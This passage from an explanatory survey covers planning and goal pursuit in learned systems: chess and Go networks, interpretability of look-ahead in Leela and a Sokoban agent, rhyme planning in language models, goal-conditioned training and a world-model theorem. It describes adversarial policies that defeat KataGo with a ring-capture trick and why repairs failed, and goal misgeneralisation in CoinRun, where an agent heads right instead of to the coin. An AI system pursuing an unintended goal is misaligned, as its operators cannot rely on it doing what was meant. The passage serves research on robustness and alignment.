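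Horde chess changes the goal. White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of them. The network finished last among six players, and its Lichess rating was better than only 8.4% of players. It won 31 of 250 tournament games as White and, judging by the table of results, 45 of 250 as Black. (The text gives 76 for Black, which appears to be the total for both colours.) The network has no input for specifying the new goal. It probably won games as Black because capturing pieces is also a good habit in ordinary chess.

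The same is true of the stronger players. *Chessformer* describes one set of networks trained to win and another, called Maia-3, trained to predict the moves of human players. Maia-3 also receives the players' ratings, so a user can ask what a beginner or a master would do, but can't ask it to aim for a draw or to protect a particular knight. These chess results show that a policy can pursue one goal with great skill after training has fixed it. They don't show that the policy could take up a different goal. Testing that would require policies that receive their goals at run time.

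### How weak players beat superhuman Go programs

A policy may also fail at its own goal if somebody looks for its weaknesses. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. In Go, players place stones to surround territory, and they capture a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo is a hybrid like Leela's engine, and it learned by playing against itself. Its strength depends on the number of visits, or search steps, it gets per move. Without search it is about as strong as a top-100 European player, and with 4,096 visits it is much stronger than any human.

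The adversary was a network trained on games against a frozen copy of KataGo. It started from random parameters and learned only from its own moves. When it searched, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It played older, weaker versions of KataGo first and moved on to stronger ones as it won more often.

The earliest successful adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search by getting it to pass too soon, when the scoring rules favoured the adversary. The researchers stopped this by forbidding KataGo to pass until passing could no longer affect the result. They then trained another adversary, which found a more serious weakness. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. For most of the game, KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%, and that estimate often falls only one move before the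 capture.

This adversary won all 1,048 games against KataGo when KataGo played without search, and 95.7% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits. Yet it plays Go badly and loses to human amateurs. A Go expert on the research team learned its strategy from its games and beat a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server more than 90% of the time. He also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost certainly beat anyone.

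### Attempts at repair

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. But Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the repaired networks, and it began to win again with a slightly different ring.

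Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, retested this repair after KataGo had received more than twice as much of the special training, and tested two others. In one, KataGo and an adversary took turns improving against each other for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's usual type of network with a vision transformer to find out whether the old design caused the weakness. New adversaries beat every version. *Beyond the Board* (2024), published by the research institute FAR.AI, reports another result for the December 2023 network.

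| Version of the Go program | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, before the special training | 10 million | 72% | Wang and colleagues |
| May 2023, after some special training | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| May 2023, after some special training | 100,000 | 17.5% | Wang and colleagues |
| December 2023, after more special training | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
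| December 2023, after more special training | 65,536 | 27% | *Beyond the Board* |
| May 2024, after further additions | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
| After nine rounds against adversaries | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

The rows don't form a smooth trend because each version faced a different adversary, some with much more training than others. The repairs did make attacks harder. One newly trained adversary beat the nine-round version in 81% of games at 512 visits, using less than 5% of that version's training computation, but won only 4% at 4,096 visits. Defending against any one fixed adversary also took little computation, but the defence didn't carry over to the next variation. Special training also left KataGo open to an unrelated trick, in which it gives away two stones for no reason and then can't legally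 recapture.

The newest network in these tests dates from May 2024. There seem to be no published tests of later networks, so it is unclear whether they still have this weakness.

### Is the policy to blame?

Search reduces KataGo's losses to the adversary but doesn't eliminate them, so its policy's reliance on shallow patterns may not fully explain them. Against the 2022 network, the adversary's win rate fell from 100% with no search to 72% with 10 million visits. At that setting, KataGo needs more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, and it still loses most of its games to an opponent that an amateur can beat.

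This is probably because the search relies on the learned value estimate wherever it stops. If that estimate rates the ring as safe, the search will too, unless it happens to follow a line of play all the way to the capture. The exact rules of Go are available at every step, but they don't correct a bad estimate at the end of a line. So the weakness is in what the program has learned, including its value estimate, and a search guided by the same learning inherits much of it. An exhaustive search wouldn't have this problem, but Go is far too large for one.

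The vision transformer also lost, so the old type of network is probably not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect training by self-play. A program that plays only copies of itself may never face an opponent that builds these rings, in which case its training wouldn't correct the misjudgement. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or letting the program keep learning while others try to exploit it.

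KataGo's repeated failures after repair also fit Yudkowsky's near-miss test for shallow patterns. A novice can learn to defend against the ring attack from a short explanation, and small changes to the ring make little difference to a human player. KataGo trained on many examples of the attack and still lost when the ring was larger or the stones inside it had a different shape.

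## Do trained policies plan inside the network?

KataGo's losses show what its network gets wrong, but not how it chooses a move. A network that plays without a search program might still have learned to work out future moves in its layers. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke et al., 2024) distinguishes plans from search. A plan is a sequence of future actions. Search means generating several plans, or parts of plans, predicting how each would turn out, and choosing the best. For example, a commuter who takes the same train every day has a plan but no longer searches for one.

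A network may not use the information that probes find in its activity, as in the maze study of GPT-OSS-20B. Researchers therefore also alter the activity and check whether the network's behaviour changes. They have done this most thoroughly with chess networks and with agents that play Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle.

### Future moves in a chess network

Leela's policy network keeps a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares and updates all the lists in every layer. A move's score depends only on the final lists for the squares the piece leaves and lands on. Jenner and colleagues guessed that if the network represented later moves at all, it would do so in the lists for the squares those moves involve.

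The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess. They discarded those that a weaker version of Leela could solve and those that Leela's own network got wrong, which left about 22,500. In one of these, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If a network judged the knight move only by how the current position looks, the h4 square would have little effect on its judgment.

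Jenner and colleagues tested this with activation patching, copying internal activity from one run of a network into another. They ran the network on the puzzle and on a slightly altered position, such as one with a piece missing. They chose alterations that strongly affected Leela's preferred move but had little effect on the weaker network's output. They then reran the original puzzle, replacing the activity for one square in one layer with the activity from the altered position. If the winning move lost probability, the network's choice had depended on the information stored at that square in that layer.

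The square where the player's second move would land was unusually important. Replacing its numbers about two-thirds of the way through the network cut the log odds of the winning move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Doing the same for the unrelated square with the largest effect in each puzzle cut the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

They also traced how this information reaches the first move. Attention heads are the parts of the network that pass information between squares, and one of Leela's 360 heads often carries information from the square where the player's second move lands to the square where the first move lands. The network calculates about 1.5 million attention values for each position, and setting only the one for this connection to zero cut the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles.

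The probe was given the landing square of the player's first move and identified the landing square of the player's second move with 92% accuracy. (The "two turns ahead" include the opponent's reply.) The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of the network with random parameters, so the probe wasn't working out the move by itself.

Together, these tests are strong evidence that the network uses information about its own next move, at least in difficult puzzles it solves. They don't show how often it does so in ordinary positions. The square of the opponent's reply was much less important, which is surprising for a system that looks ahead. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be obvious in most of these puzzles.

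*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the player's third and fourth moves. The probes were less accurate for moves further ahead, and their accuracy for the fourth move was low, though still better than on a random network. The head that carries information back from the second move also does so from later moves when the pattern of captures is similar. The network therefore seems to reuse one mechanism at different depths instead of learning a separate rule for each.

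Cruz also looked for evidence that the network considers alternative moves, using 609 puzzles with two roughly equal first moves, each of which the network chose about half the time. Disrupting the information about how one move would continue often made the network more likely to choose the other. This is closer to search, because the continuations of both moves affect the choice between them. But Cruz couldn't determine whether the network was planning or using sophisticated pattern matching. A learned pattern such as "a sacrifice here opens that file for the rook" would link the same squares without the network predicting the position that follows.

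### Solutions that the network finds and drops

Leela's network can also look ahead correctly and still choose the wrong move. Sandmann and colleagues found this by checking which move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. They removed the later layers' contributions and applied the network's usual final step to the result.

In the earlier puzzle with the knight move to g3, the network first preferred queen moves, then captures, then checks, then a quiet rook move, and only at the end the knight sacrifice. The earlier choices shown would all have lost, but each followed a recognisable rule of thumb. Playing strength also rose unevenly in a tournament between the partial networks.

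| Layers used | Rating |
|---|---|
| 0 | 351 |
| 1 | 609 |
| 6 | 993 |
| 11 | 1082 |
| 13 | 1356 |
| 14 | 1670 |
| 15 (full network) | 2268 |

The last layer alone adds almost 600 rating points. The lower ratings may understate what the earlier layers contain, because training corrected only the network's final output.

In 8,648 puzzles, the network ranks the right move first, but its late layers then replace it with a wrong one. Almost half of these puzzles end in checkmate, and about half of those are mates in two. Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner's tests on these puzzles to find out whether look-ahead had failed. The effects followed the same pattern as on solved puzzles but were somewhat smaller, and the probe was up to 79% accurate, compared with 90% on solved puzzles.

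Among the puzzles where look-ahead was clearly present and the right move was still in first place just before the last layer, setting the same single attention value to zero removed the right move from first place in 29.9%. Those solutions evidently depended on look-ahead. The others may have relied on it through other connections, or on something simpler.

To find out what displaced the right answers, Sandmann and colleagues used steering, which shifts a network's behaviour by adding a chosen pattern to its activity. Using ordinary positions, they identified a change in activity that would make the network give more weight to reducing the opponent's threats. They then applied the opposite change just before the last layer, which recovered the right answer in 71.7% of the 8,648 puzzles.

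On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same steering led the network to solve 519 that it had previously failed and fail 129 that it had previously solved. The newly solved puzzles included 34.4% of those that no layer had solved, so steering does more than restore answers that an earlier layer found and a later one dropped. It also makes the network less cautious, which usually helps on puzzles. The experiment is good evidence that excessive caution causes many of the failures, but weaker evidence that in each case the network had already found the solution and rejected it out of caution.

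In 97.0% of the 8,648 puzzles, the network's value output rated the position after the right move above the one after the move the network chose. A simple program that played out both moves and compared these ratings would have found most of the solutions. This probably helps explain why looking even one move ahead improved Leela's play in Ruoss and colleagues' tests.

### Candidate moves side by side

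A search program such as Stockfish examines one line of play after another, but a network with 15 layers has little room to do this. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin and colleagues (2026) found signs that a newer Leela network handles its candidate moves in parallel. They separated the network's activity into "features", patterns that each respond to something fairly specific, such as one of the player's own pawns or a square that a bishop can reach. For each of the two most probable moves in a position, they listed the 100 features that most affected that move's probability.

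The two lists had an average overlap of only 7.05%, which corresponds to about 13 shared features out of 100. When the network was confident about its choice, the overlap was 1.63%, or about 3 shared features out of 100. Removing a feature from one move's list also affected later features in that list much more than those in the other.

A network can evaluate many moves in parallel without more layers. However, the low overlap in features between moves doesn't show that the network predicts and compares the consequences of each move. Separate rules of thumb for each move would also share few features, particularly since each move's score comes from the squares it involves.

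Lin and colleagues describe a position in which White can checkmate at once with the queen. The network gave this move a probability of 28.8%, lower than the 35.8% it gave a pawn capture. Removing White's pawn on g2, which plays no part in the checkmate, raised the queen move's probability to 91.7%. Leaving the pawn on the board but suppressing the feature that detects it had almost the same effect. Lin and colleagues conclude that the network was giving too much weight to defence.

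The network clearly fails the near-miss test here, since the checkmate is equally decisive with or without the pawn. This is only one position, chosen for illustration, but the failure resembles those that Sandmann and colleagues found in a different Leela network. A search program ranks checkmate above every other consideration, whereas in these networks it seems to be one contribution to a move's score that others can outweigh.

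### How a Sokoban agent plans

The best evidence of planning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player walks around a small grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so a careless push against a wall can make the puzzle unsolvable. Researchers have studied an agent called a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), which Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It learns from reward and receives no model of the game's rules.

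The DRC's internal activity has the same layout as the puzzle, with a list of numbers for each square. Before each move, the agent runs its three layers three times and carries the resulting activity over to the next move. Each move therefore takes a fixed amount of computation, but unlike Leela's network, the agent can keep working on the same plan over many moves.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions. They trained probes to predict whether the agent would later push a box off a given square, and in which direction. Each probe had only 160 parameters and received only the network's activity for that square. These probes did far better than similar ones given the picture of the puzzle instead,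 so the agent's network had already done most of the computation needed for the predictions.

When Bush and colleagues drew the predicted pushes as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. In one level, the agent formed a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. It also formed plans in levels with extra boxes and in levels where walls appeared and disappeared. These are individual examples and don't show how often the agent succeeded.

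To test whether the agent acts on its plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally takes the short route. They tried to steer it onto the long route by adding the probes' pattern for "never" to squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. When the routes were for the agent, it solved the level by the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer they changed. When the routes were for a box, it did so in 56% to 81%. Adding random patterns of similar size worked in 4% to 34%.

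### Extra time to think

If the agent is working out a plan, extra time before it moves should help. Taufeeque and colleagues report that letting the network run for six steps on an unchanged puzzle raised its success rate by 4.7%, with larger gains on harder levels. In the levels that the agent solved only with the extra time, it otherwise pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early. Beyond 16 extra steps, the success rate fell slightly.

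The agent also gets extra time to plan by sometimes walking in a circle without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 of these loops, most of which began in the first five steps of a level. The plan they decoded from the agent's activity improved about 60% faster during loops than at comparable moments outside them. Giving the agent six steps without a penalty at the start removed about three-quarters of the early loops. Nobody programmed this behavior. The agent apparently learned it in training because the extra planning time was worth the lost reward.

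Researchers found that probes could predict the movements of boxes 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. But they saw no sign that the agent held several complete plans at once and compared their values. They concluded, with low confidence, that the agent improves a plan step by step without searching.

### The mechanism behind the plan

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) worked out much of the mechanism. For each square, certain numbers in the network stand for directions. A high value for "right" means a box on that square will go right. The network sets the first values next to boxes and targets, and fixed connections then extend each route to neighbouring squares. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a route and erase it so another can take its place.

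When two routes lead away from the same box, their values suppress each other until the stronger one wins. In a level with two equally good routes, both were visible at first, but then one disappeared. When the researchers removed the connections that caused this suppression, both routes remained.

This resembles the cell-numbering method for the robot on the 20 by 20 grid. Training by reward can evidently produce a similar method, at least in a network whose layout suits the task. The connections also contain part of a world model, since they encode which square a box will reach when it moves in a given direction.

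To check that the agent depends on these numbers, the researchers erased its memory of the 59 groups of numbers that hold the routes, which lowered its success rate by 57.6%. Erasing its memory of the other 37 groups lowered it by 10.5%. They found the same kind of mechanism in four more networks that they trained from different random starting points.

They argue that the agent is an optimiser in Hubinger's sense, because it searches internally and has learned values that guide its choices. This claim goes further than the earlier study's, and whether it holds depends on how broadly one defines search. The agent chooses between competing routes, but it doesn't calculate a score for each complete plan. It tends to take short routes because they are the first to connect a box to a target. The researchers used this to make it take the longer of two routes.

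The procedure is general in form, but its settings suit the puzzles the agent trained on. Taufeeque and colleagues had earlier replaced the agent's output stage so it could play on grids larger than the 10 by 10 ones used in training. It could solve simple zigzag levels up to 15 by 15 but no larger, however much time it had to compute. In the later study, making the route-extending connections 1.4 times as strong let it solve a 40 by 40 level. The original strength had apparently been too low to keep such a long route active. A conventional route-finding program has no setting that must be adjusted for the size of the maze.

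It isn't clear how far these findings apply to other systems. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a version of Mini PacMan and in a different type of network playing Sokoban. But they say it is unknown whether a general-purpose agent can learn to plan in a general environment.

### Planning a rhyme

Language models produce one token at a time, but they sometimes prepare for words that come much later. In the best-known example, from 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes rhyming couplets. After a first line ending in "grab it", the model's internal activity represented "rabbit" as a candidate ending before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed that candidate, the model wrote a different line with another rhyme.

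Training a model to predict the next word can produce this behaviour because a poet's choice of words in the middle of a line depends on the rhyme at the end. A model that anticipates the rhyme will predict those words better. In an example from *Where's the Plan?* (2026), the first line ends in "fright" and the second is "and hoped that dawn would end the night". The words "dawn would end the" make sense as preparation for "night".

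*What's the plan?* (2026) divides this process into forward planning, where information about the coming rhyme appears at the end of the first line, and backward planning, where that information influences the words leading up to the rhyme. The study reports evidence of implicit planning in 23 open-weight models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, so the behaviour isn't limited to the largest models.

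*Where's the Plan?* sets a stricter standard for saying that a particular part of a model does the planning. A probe must be able to read the coming rhyme from that part's activity. Activation patching, here replacing that activity with activity from a run aimed at a different rhyme, must also redirect the model to that rhyme.

Planning a rhyme requires less foresight than solving a Sokoban level. The model only needs to keep track of one word or sound for a single line, and most wordings that lead to it are acceptable. It doesn't have to predict how its choices will change the situation. Taufeeque and colleagues also point out that the explanations in Lindsey's study hold only for the prompts examined, whereas their account of the Sokoban agent is based on the network's connections and applies to any level. A model that can plan a rhyme may still represent very little of a route internally,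 as GPT-OSS-20B did in the maze study before it wrote out its reasoning.

### Arithmetic by rules of thumb

Language models often do arithmetic without a proper method. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues found in a 2025 paper that the models they studied relied on many simple heuristics. Each heuristic recognised a pattern in the numbers, such as a result within a certain range, and made the matching answers more likely. The heuristics usually produced the right answer in combination, though none did so alone.

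For example, a model could add 36 and 59 by combining two rules. One rule is that a number in the middle thirties plus one in the high fifties is between 90 and 98. The other is that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Only 95 satisfies both. Lindsey and colleagues found a similar combination of rough size and last digit in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The rule about last digits works for whole numbers of any length. The rule about size has to be learned for each range and is likely to become unreliable for long numbers that are rare in the training text. A child who has learned to carry digits can add numbers of any length, given enough paper and time.

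Some networks do arithmetic differently. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues showed that a small network trained only on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, had learned a general method based on rotations. That network had one operation to learn and trained on it for a long time. Sums are a small part of a language model's training text, so rough rules may reduce its errors enough that training puts little pressure on it to find a better method. This explanation would fit both Yudkowsky's expectation that general procedures win when many problems share them and the objection that training favours whatever reduces errors soonest.

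### Are heuristics and planning alternatives?

The Sokoban agent suggests that heuristics and planning partly overlap. Each of its connections is a simple local rule, or heuristic, such as "if a route goes right from this square, continue it on the next square". By applying these rules repeatedly to the whole grid, the agent builds routes, detects obstacles and corrects mistakes, which looks like planning to someone watching it solve a level.

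In Leela's network, look-ahead and a general preference for safety both contribute to a move's score. When they favor different moves, the outcome depends on their relative strength, which training tuned for ordinary games. Finding a planning mechanism in a network is therefore not enough to predict what the network will do.

A procedure that works on any case of a certain kind still differs from a collection of rules that covers only familiar cases. We can tell them apart by testing how far each one generalizes. The Sokoban agent goes much further than the rough rules for addition, though the size of its training puzzles limited it too. Leela's look-ahead falls somewhere in between. It works in positions the network has never seen, but it weakens after about four of the player's own moves and can be overridden when the network gives undue weight to a pawn.

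These examples also come from settings that make planning easy to learn. In Sokoban, the agent sees exactly where a box goes after every push, and the rule never changes. The effects of a price change in a shop are much harder to learn. The Sokoban agent's goal is also fixed. It builds its routes back from the marked targets, so it can handle targets in new places, but it has no input for telling it to leave one box where it is.

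## Can one learned system pursue goals it was not trained on?

It would be easy to give the Sokoban agent an input for "leave this box where it is", but harder to train it to obey that input, and harder still to train it to obey instructions that never came up in training. An agent with an open-ended objective can hardly do without this last ability, because nobody can list in advance all the smaller goals it will have to pursue. A shopkeeper who has to stay profitable, for example, may need to clear a freezer one day and win back a supplier the next.

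### Learning from missed targets

Suppose the robot on the 20 by 20 grid is learning to go wherever its owner tells it. At the start of each attempt, a program picks a target cell at random and adds it to the policy's input. The robot gets a reward of 1 if it reaches the target within 50 moves and 0 otherwise. An untrained robot wanders and rarely arrives. *GCHR* (2025) explains that an agent that never reaches its goal gets no learning signal.

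The most common remedy is Hindsight Experience Replay, which Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced in 2017. If the robot's target was the north-east corner and it finished beside the south wall, the attempt failed. But the record of its moves is a perfectly good example of how to reach that spot by the south wall. The training program therefore stores each move again with a different goal:

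(s, a, s′, g) with reward 0 → (s, a, s′, g′) with reward 1 if s′ achieves g′

Here s is the robot's position, a is its move, s′ is where the move took it, g is the original target and g′ is the substitute. The swap is legitimate because the commanded goal doesn't affect how the environment responds, as *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) points out. A step east leads to the same cell whatever the target was. However, the robot might have moved differently if its target had been the south wall, so the learning algorithm must be able to learn from moves the current policy wouldn't make.

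Any cell that the robot reaches later in an attempt can serve as the substitute goal for an earlier move, so an attempt of 50 moves yields up to 50 + 49 + … + 1 = 1,275 training examples. The first substitute goals are easy, since even a wandering robot reaches them. As the policy improves, the robot finishes closer to its real targets, and the substitute goals become more like those targets. *Hindsight Task Relabelling* (2021) describes this as an implicit curriculum.

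The method assumes that every goal is either met or not met, and that a program can identify the single goal any state achieves. Both assumptions hold when the goals are cells on a grid, but the state of a shop at the end of a month meets countless goals at once. Relabelling a month that made £312 as a success at "make £312" teaches the agent to reach a figure that nobody wants. Relabelling can also mislead the agent when the result depended on luck. If the shopkeeper orders 500 ice creams and an unexpected heatwave sells them all, the relabelled record makes a reckless order look like a reliable way to sell 500 ice creams.

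### New tasks in game worlds

To test whether a policy can handle new goals, researchers need many goals, some of which they keep out of training. In 2021 DeepMind built XLand, a set of 3D worlds and multiplayer games generated by a program. Its goals combine simple conditions about objects and players, such as standing near one object while staying out of an opponent's sight. By DeepMind's count, its final generation of agents trained on about 3.4 million different tasks.

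*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes agents that learned from reward, without human demonstrations. Each generation began by learning from the best agent of the previous one. The paper reports that the agents showed broad ability on held-out tasks and failed completely on only a small percentage, which people couldn't do either. This is good evidence that one network can pursue many goals. But the held-out tasks used the same kinds of objects and conditions as the training tasks, so the agents were mostly handling new combinations of familiar parts.

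DeepMind's next system, the adaptive agent AdA, got several tries at each unfamiliar task. Its parameters stayed fixed during the test, so any improvement had to come from what it remembered of earlier tries. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) compares it with human players on 30 hand-written, held-out tasks. Both improved with practice on most tasks, and AdA often improved at least as quickly as the humans, especially in the first few tries. This claim is about the speed of improvement, and one version of the comparison scales the agent's and humans' scores separately, which removes any difference in how well they played.

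AdA's results suggest that a fixed policy can contain a learned procedure for finding out what works. This matters for open-ended objectives, where the agent can't know everything it needs at the start. However, the tasks were short, and the agent could restart each one after a mistake, which isn't possible when, for example, a shopkeeper loses a supplier's trust.

*SIMA 2* (Bolton, Lerchner and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent Google DeepMind agent for virtual worlds. The agent uses the language model Gemini, takes instructions in ordinary language, and plays by looking at the screen and controlling a virtual keyboard and mouse. DeepMind tested it in games it was not trained on, including the Viking survival game ASKA, where it outperformed its predecessor. DeepMind said it still had trouble with long tasks that need many steps of reasoning.

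An instruction such as "build a shelter" may be new to SIMA 2 in a particular game, but it is harder to say whether the goal itself is new, because the underlying Gemini model was trained on a lot of text about shelters. The XLand agents learned about goals only inside XLand, so a new combination of conditions was new to the whole system. SIMA 2 is closer to what a shop owner would want, because the owner could type the goal, but its success on an unseen game is weaker evidence that it can pursue an entirely unfamiliar goal.

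### The right skill and the wrong goal

A policy can also stay competent in a new situation while pursuing a goal its trainers did not intend. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The standard example is CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left end of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward of 10 for reaching a coin.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent trained on levels where a coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still got past the obstacles, but it often missed the coin and carried on to the end of the level. The reward was specified correctly, since the agent earned it only by getting the coin. But in every training level, going to the coin and going to the right end earned the same reward, so training did not favour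 the intended goal.

Success rates can hide this failure. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that trained on 100,000 levels and then got the coin in 59.13% of levels where the coin had been moved. This is weak evidence that the agent was ever pursuing the coin, because a baseline agent, used to measure how often a player picks up the coin in passing, got it in 55.50%. The difference of 3.63 percentage points could easily come from the trained agent being better at staying alive, and that agent didn't turn back for coins it had passed.

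More varied training helps a lot. In the 2021 experiments, goal misgeneralisation became less common as more of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that when the coin could be anywhere in the rightmost 20% of a training level, the agent learned to find it anywhere in the level. A little variation is enough to separate the two goals, because running to the wall no longer always earns the reward if the coin is slightly to the left of it.

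But the developers have to know which two goals the agent might confuse, and a real task may have many such goals. The *CoinRun* study tried to avoid this requirement by letting an agent continue learning on the new levels without reward information, and it reports that this agent generalised to the coin. GPT-OSS-20B's trips to collect useless keys in the maze study may be a related failure.

A goal input wouldn't solve the problem by itself. If the CoinRun agent had received the words "get the coin" in every training level, it could have ignored them or learned that they meant "go right", and still earned the same rewards as an agent that understood them. The same could happen to an agent trained on shops in years when higher sales always brought higher profits. Told to maximise profit, it might pursue sales, and the mistake would appear only when a discount attracted many customers but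 lost money on each of them.

### A theorem about agents with many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves something these experiments don't show, which is that an agent must learn a model of its environment to achieve a wide enough range of goals. An observer who knows only how such an agent responds to different goals can work out approximately what each action does in the environment. The proof contradicts, for such agents, the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that the world is its own best model, so an intelligent system can react to what it senses without representing the world internally.

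Their environment has a finite number of states. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P. The agent can always see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other, perhaps after many attempts. A world model here is a set of estimates of these probabilities.

To meet a simple goal, the agent must be in a certain state, or take a certain action in that state, either now, at the next step, or eventually. Several simple goals can be joined into a sequence that the agent must complete in order, and the number of goals in the sequence is its depth, n. "Reach the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher" has a depth of 2. Goals can also include alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot may be allowed either to repair a machine or to find an engineer. The depth is then that of the longest alternative.

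For every goal up to depth n, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability, where δ is the maximum failure rate. If the best policy would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.25, the agent has to succeed at least 60% of the time. This is what Richens and colleagues mean by bounded regret. They assume nothing about how the agent works or was trained, except that its choices aren't random.

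### Reading predictions from choices

To see how the method works, imagine that the robot has to push through a stiff door, which opens 70% of the time and closes again afterwards. An observer doesn't know this figure and can't look inside the robot, but can give it goals. The observer offers a choice between two:

- Press the red button, then get through the door at most k times in 10 pushes.
- Press the green button, then get through it more than k times in 10 pushes.

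The robot must choose a button before it pushes the door, so its first action shows which result it treats as more likely. A perfect agent presses green when k is 6, because the probability of getting through at most 6 times is only 35%. It presses red when k is 7, because the probability of getting through at most 7 times is 62%. The switch at 7 gives an estimate of (7 − ½)/10 = 0.65. With 100 pushes, the switch comes at 70 and gives an estimate of 0.695.

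Each push adds two sub-goals, one for going to the door and pushing it and one for the result, and the button adds another. Ten pushes therefore require a depth of 21, and a hundred require 201. An imperfect agent may switch a little too early or too late, but it can't be far out without breaking its success guarantee. Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the estimate P̂ is at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

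For the door, where P is 0.7, the limits are as follows.

| Goal depth n | Perfect agent (δ = 0) | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| 201 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| 2,001 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

Depth can make up for low competence. An agent with only a tenth of the best possible success rate at depth 201 has the same error limit as a perfect agent at depth 21. So even an unreliable agent must have learned much about its environment if it has some success with very long sequences of goals. For a nearly perfect agent and deep goals, the error falls faster than the limits in the table, roughly in proportion to 1/n.

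The guarantee is weaker for rare events. If the door opened only 1% of the time, the error limit for a perfect agent at depth 21 would be about 3 percentage points, so the agent could treat the door as permanently shut. In a shop, the theorem might guarantee that an agent knows how customers respond to ordinary price changes, but not that it knows how likely the freezer is to fail.

The agent doesn't have to be good at every possible goal, because the proof uses only about n of these either-or goals for each probability. Richens and colleagues suggest that this could explain how broad abilities emerge in training. To learn a modest set of simple tasks, an agent may have to acquire enough information about its environment for, in principle, any task there.

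### Why looking one step ahead is different

An agent that cares only about the next moment can act perfectly without knowing any of these probabilities. If its goal is to be on the other side of the door immediately, it only needs to know that pushing is the option most likely to work. It would push whether pushing worked 90% of the time or 9%, as long as everything else worked less often.

Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can learn nothing definite about the probabilities from such an agent, even by trying every possible one-step goal. Any set of choices is compatible with a world where all actions have the same effects, because every choice would be equally good there. The probability of a given result in that world could be anything from 0 to 1.

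Longer goals matter because they let the observer count repeated results. The robot has to compare the door's success rate with a threshold the observer sets, which takes more than ranking its options. A thermostat never faces such a choice. It can keep a room comfortable by responding to the current temperature, and its behaviour won't reveal how quickly the heater warms the room.

The theorem also doesn't apply to a chess network such as Leela's, because an observer can't vary its goal. Skill at one objective, however difficult, isn't the kind of generality the proof requires.

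### A recoverable model is not a planner

The grid robot's 40-kilobyte lookup table shows how little the theorem implies about what happens inside an agent. The table has no separate record of the walls, but an observer can recover them from it. For each pair of neighbouring cells, the observer looks up how to get from one to the other. There is a wall between them unless the entry is a step straight across. After 760 look-ups, one for each boundary, the observer has a complete map.

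The table therefore contains a world model in the theorem's sense, although a robot using it never plans. Richens and colleagues say their theorem establishes that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

This weakens the argument that the theorem rules out pursuing many goals through pattern recognition. The theorem shows only that a system cannot pursue many goals without acquiring information about how the environment works. A system could still store that information as a huge collection of memorised responses, although the number of possible goals makes this impractical in most environments.

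Richens and colleagues tested their method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random experience and used a simpler version of the either-or questions. With questions up to depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the method still worked well because the average failure rate was low.

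However, these agents already had explicit world models. They estimated the probabilities from experience and calculated their choices from those estimates. The questioning procedure used only their choices, so the experiment is a fair test of whether an observer can recover a model from behaviour. It doesn't show that an agent without a built-in model would learn one, or that the method would work on a large neural network.

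### How far the assumptions reach

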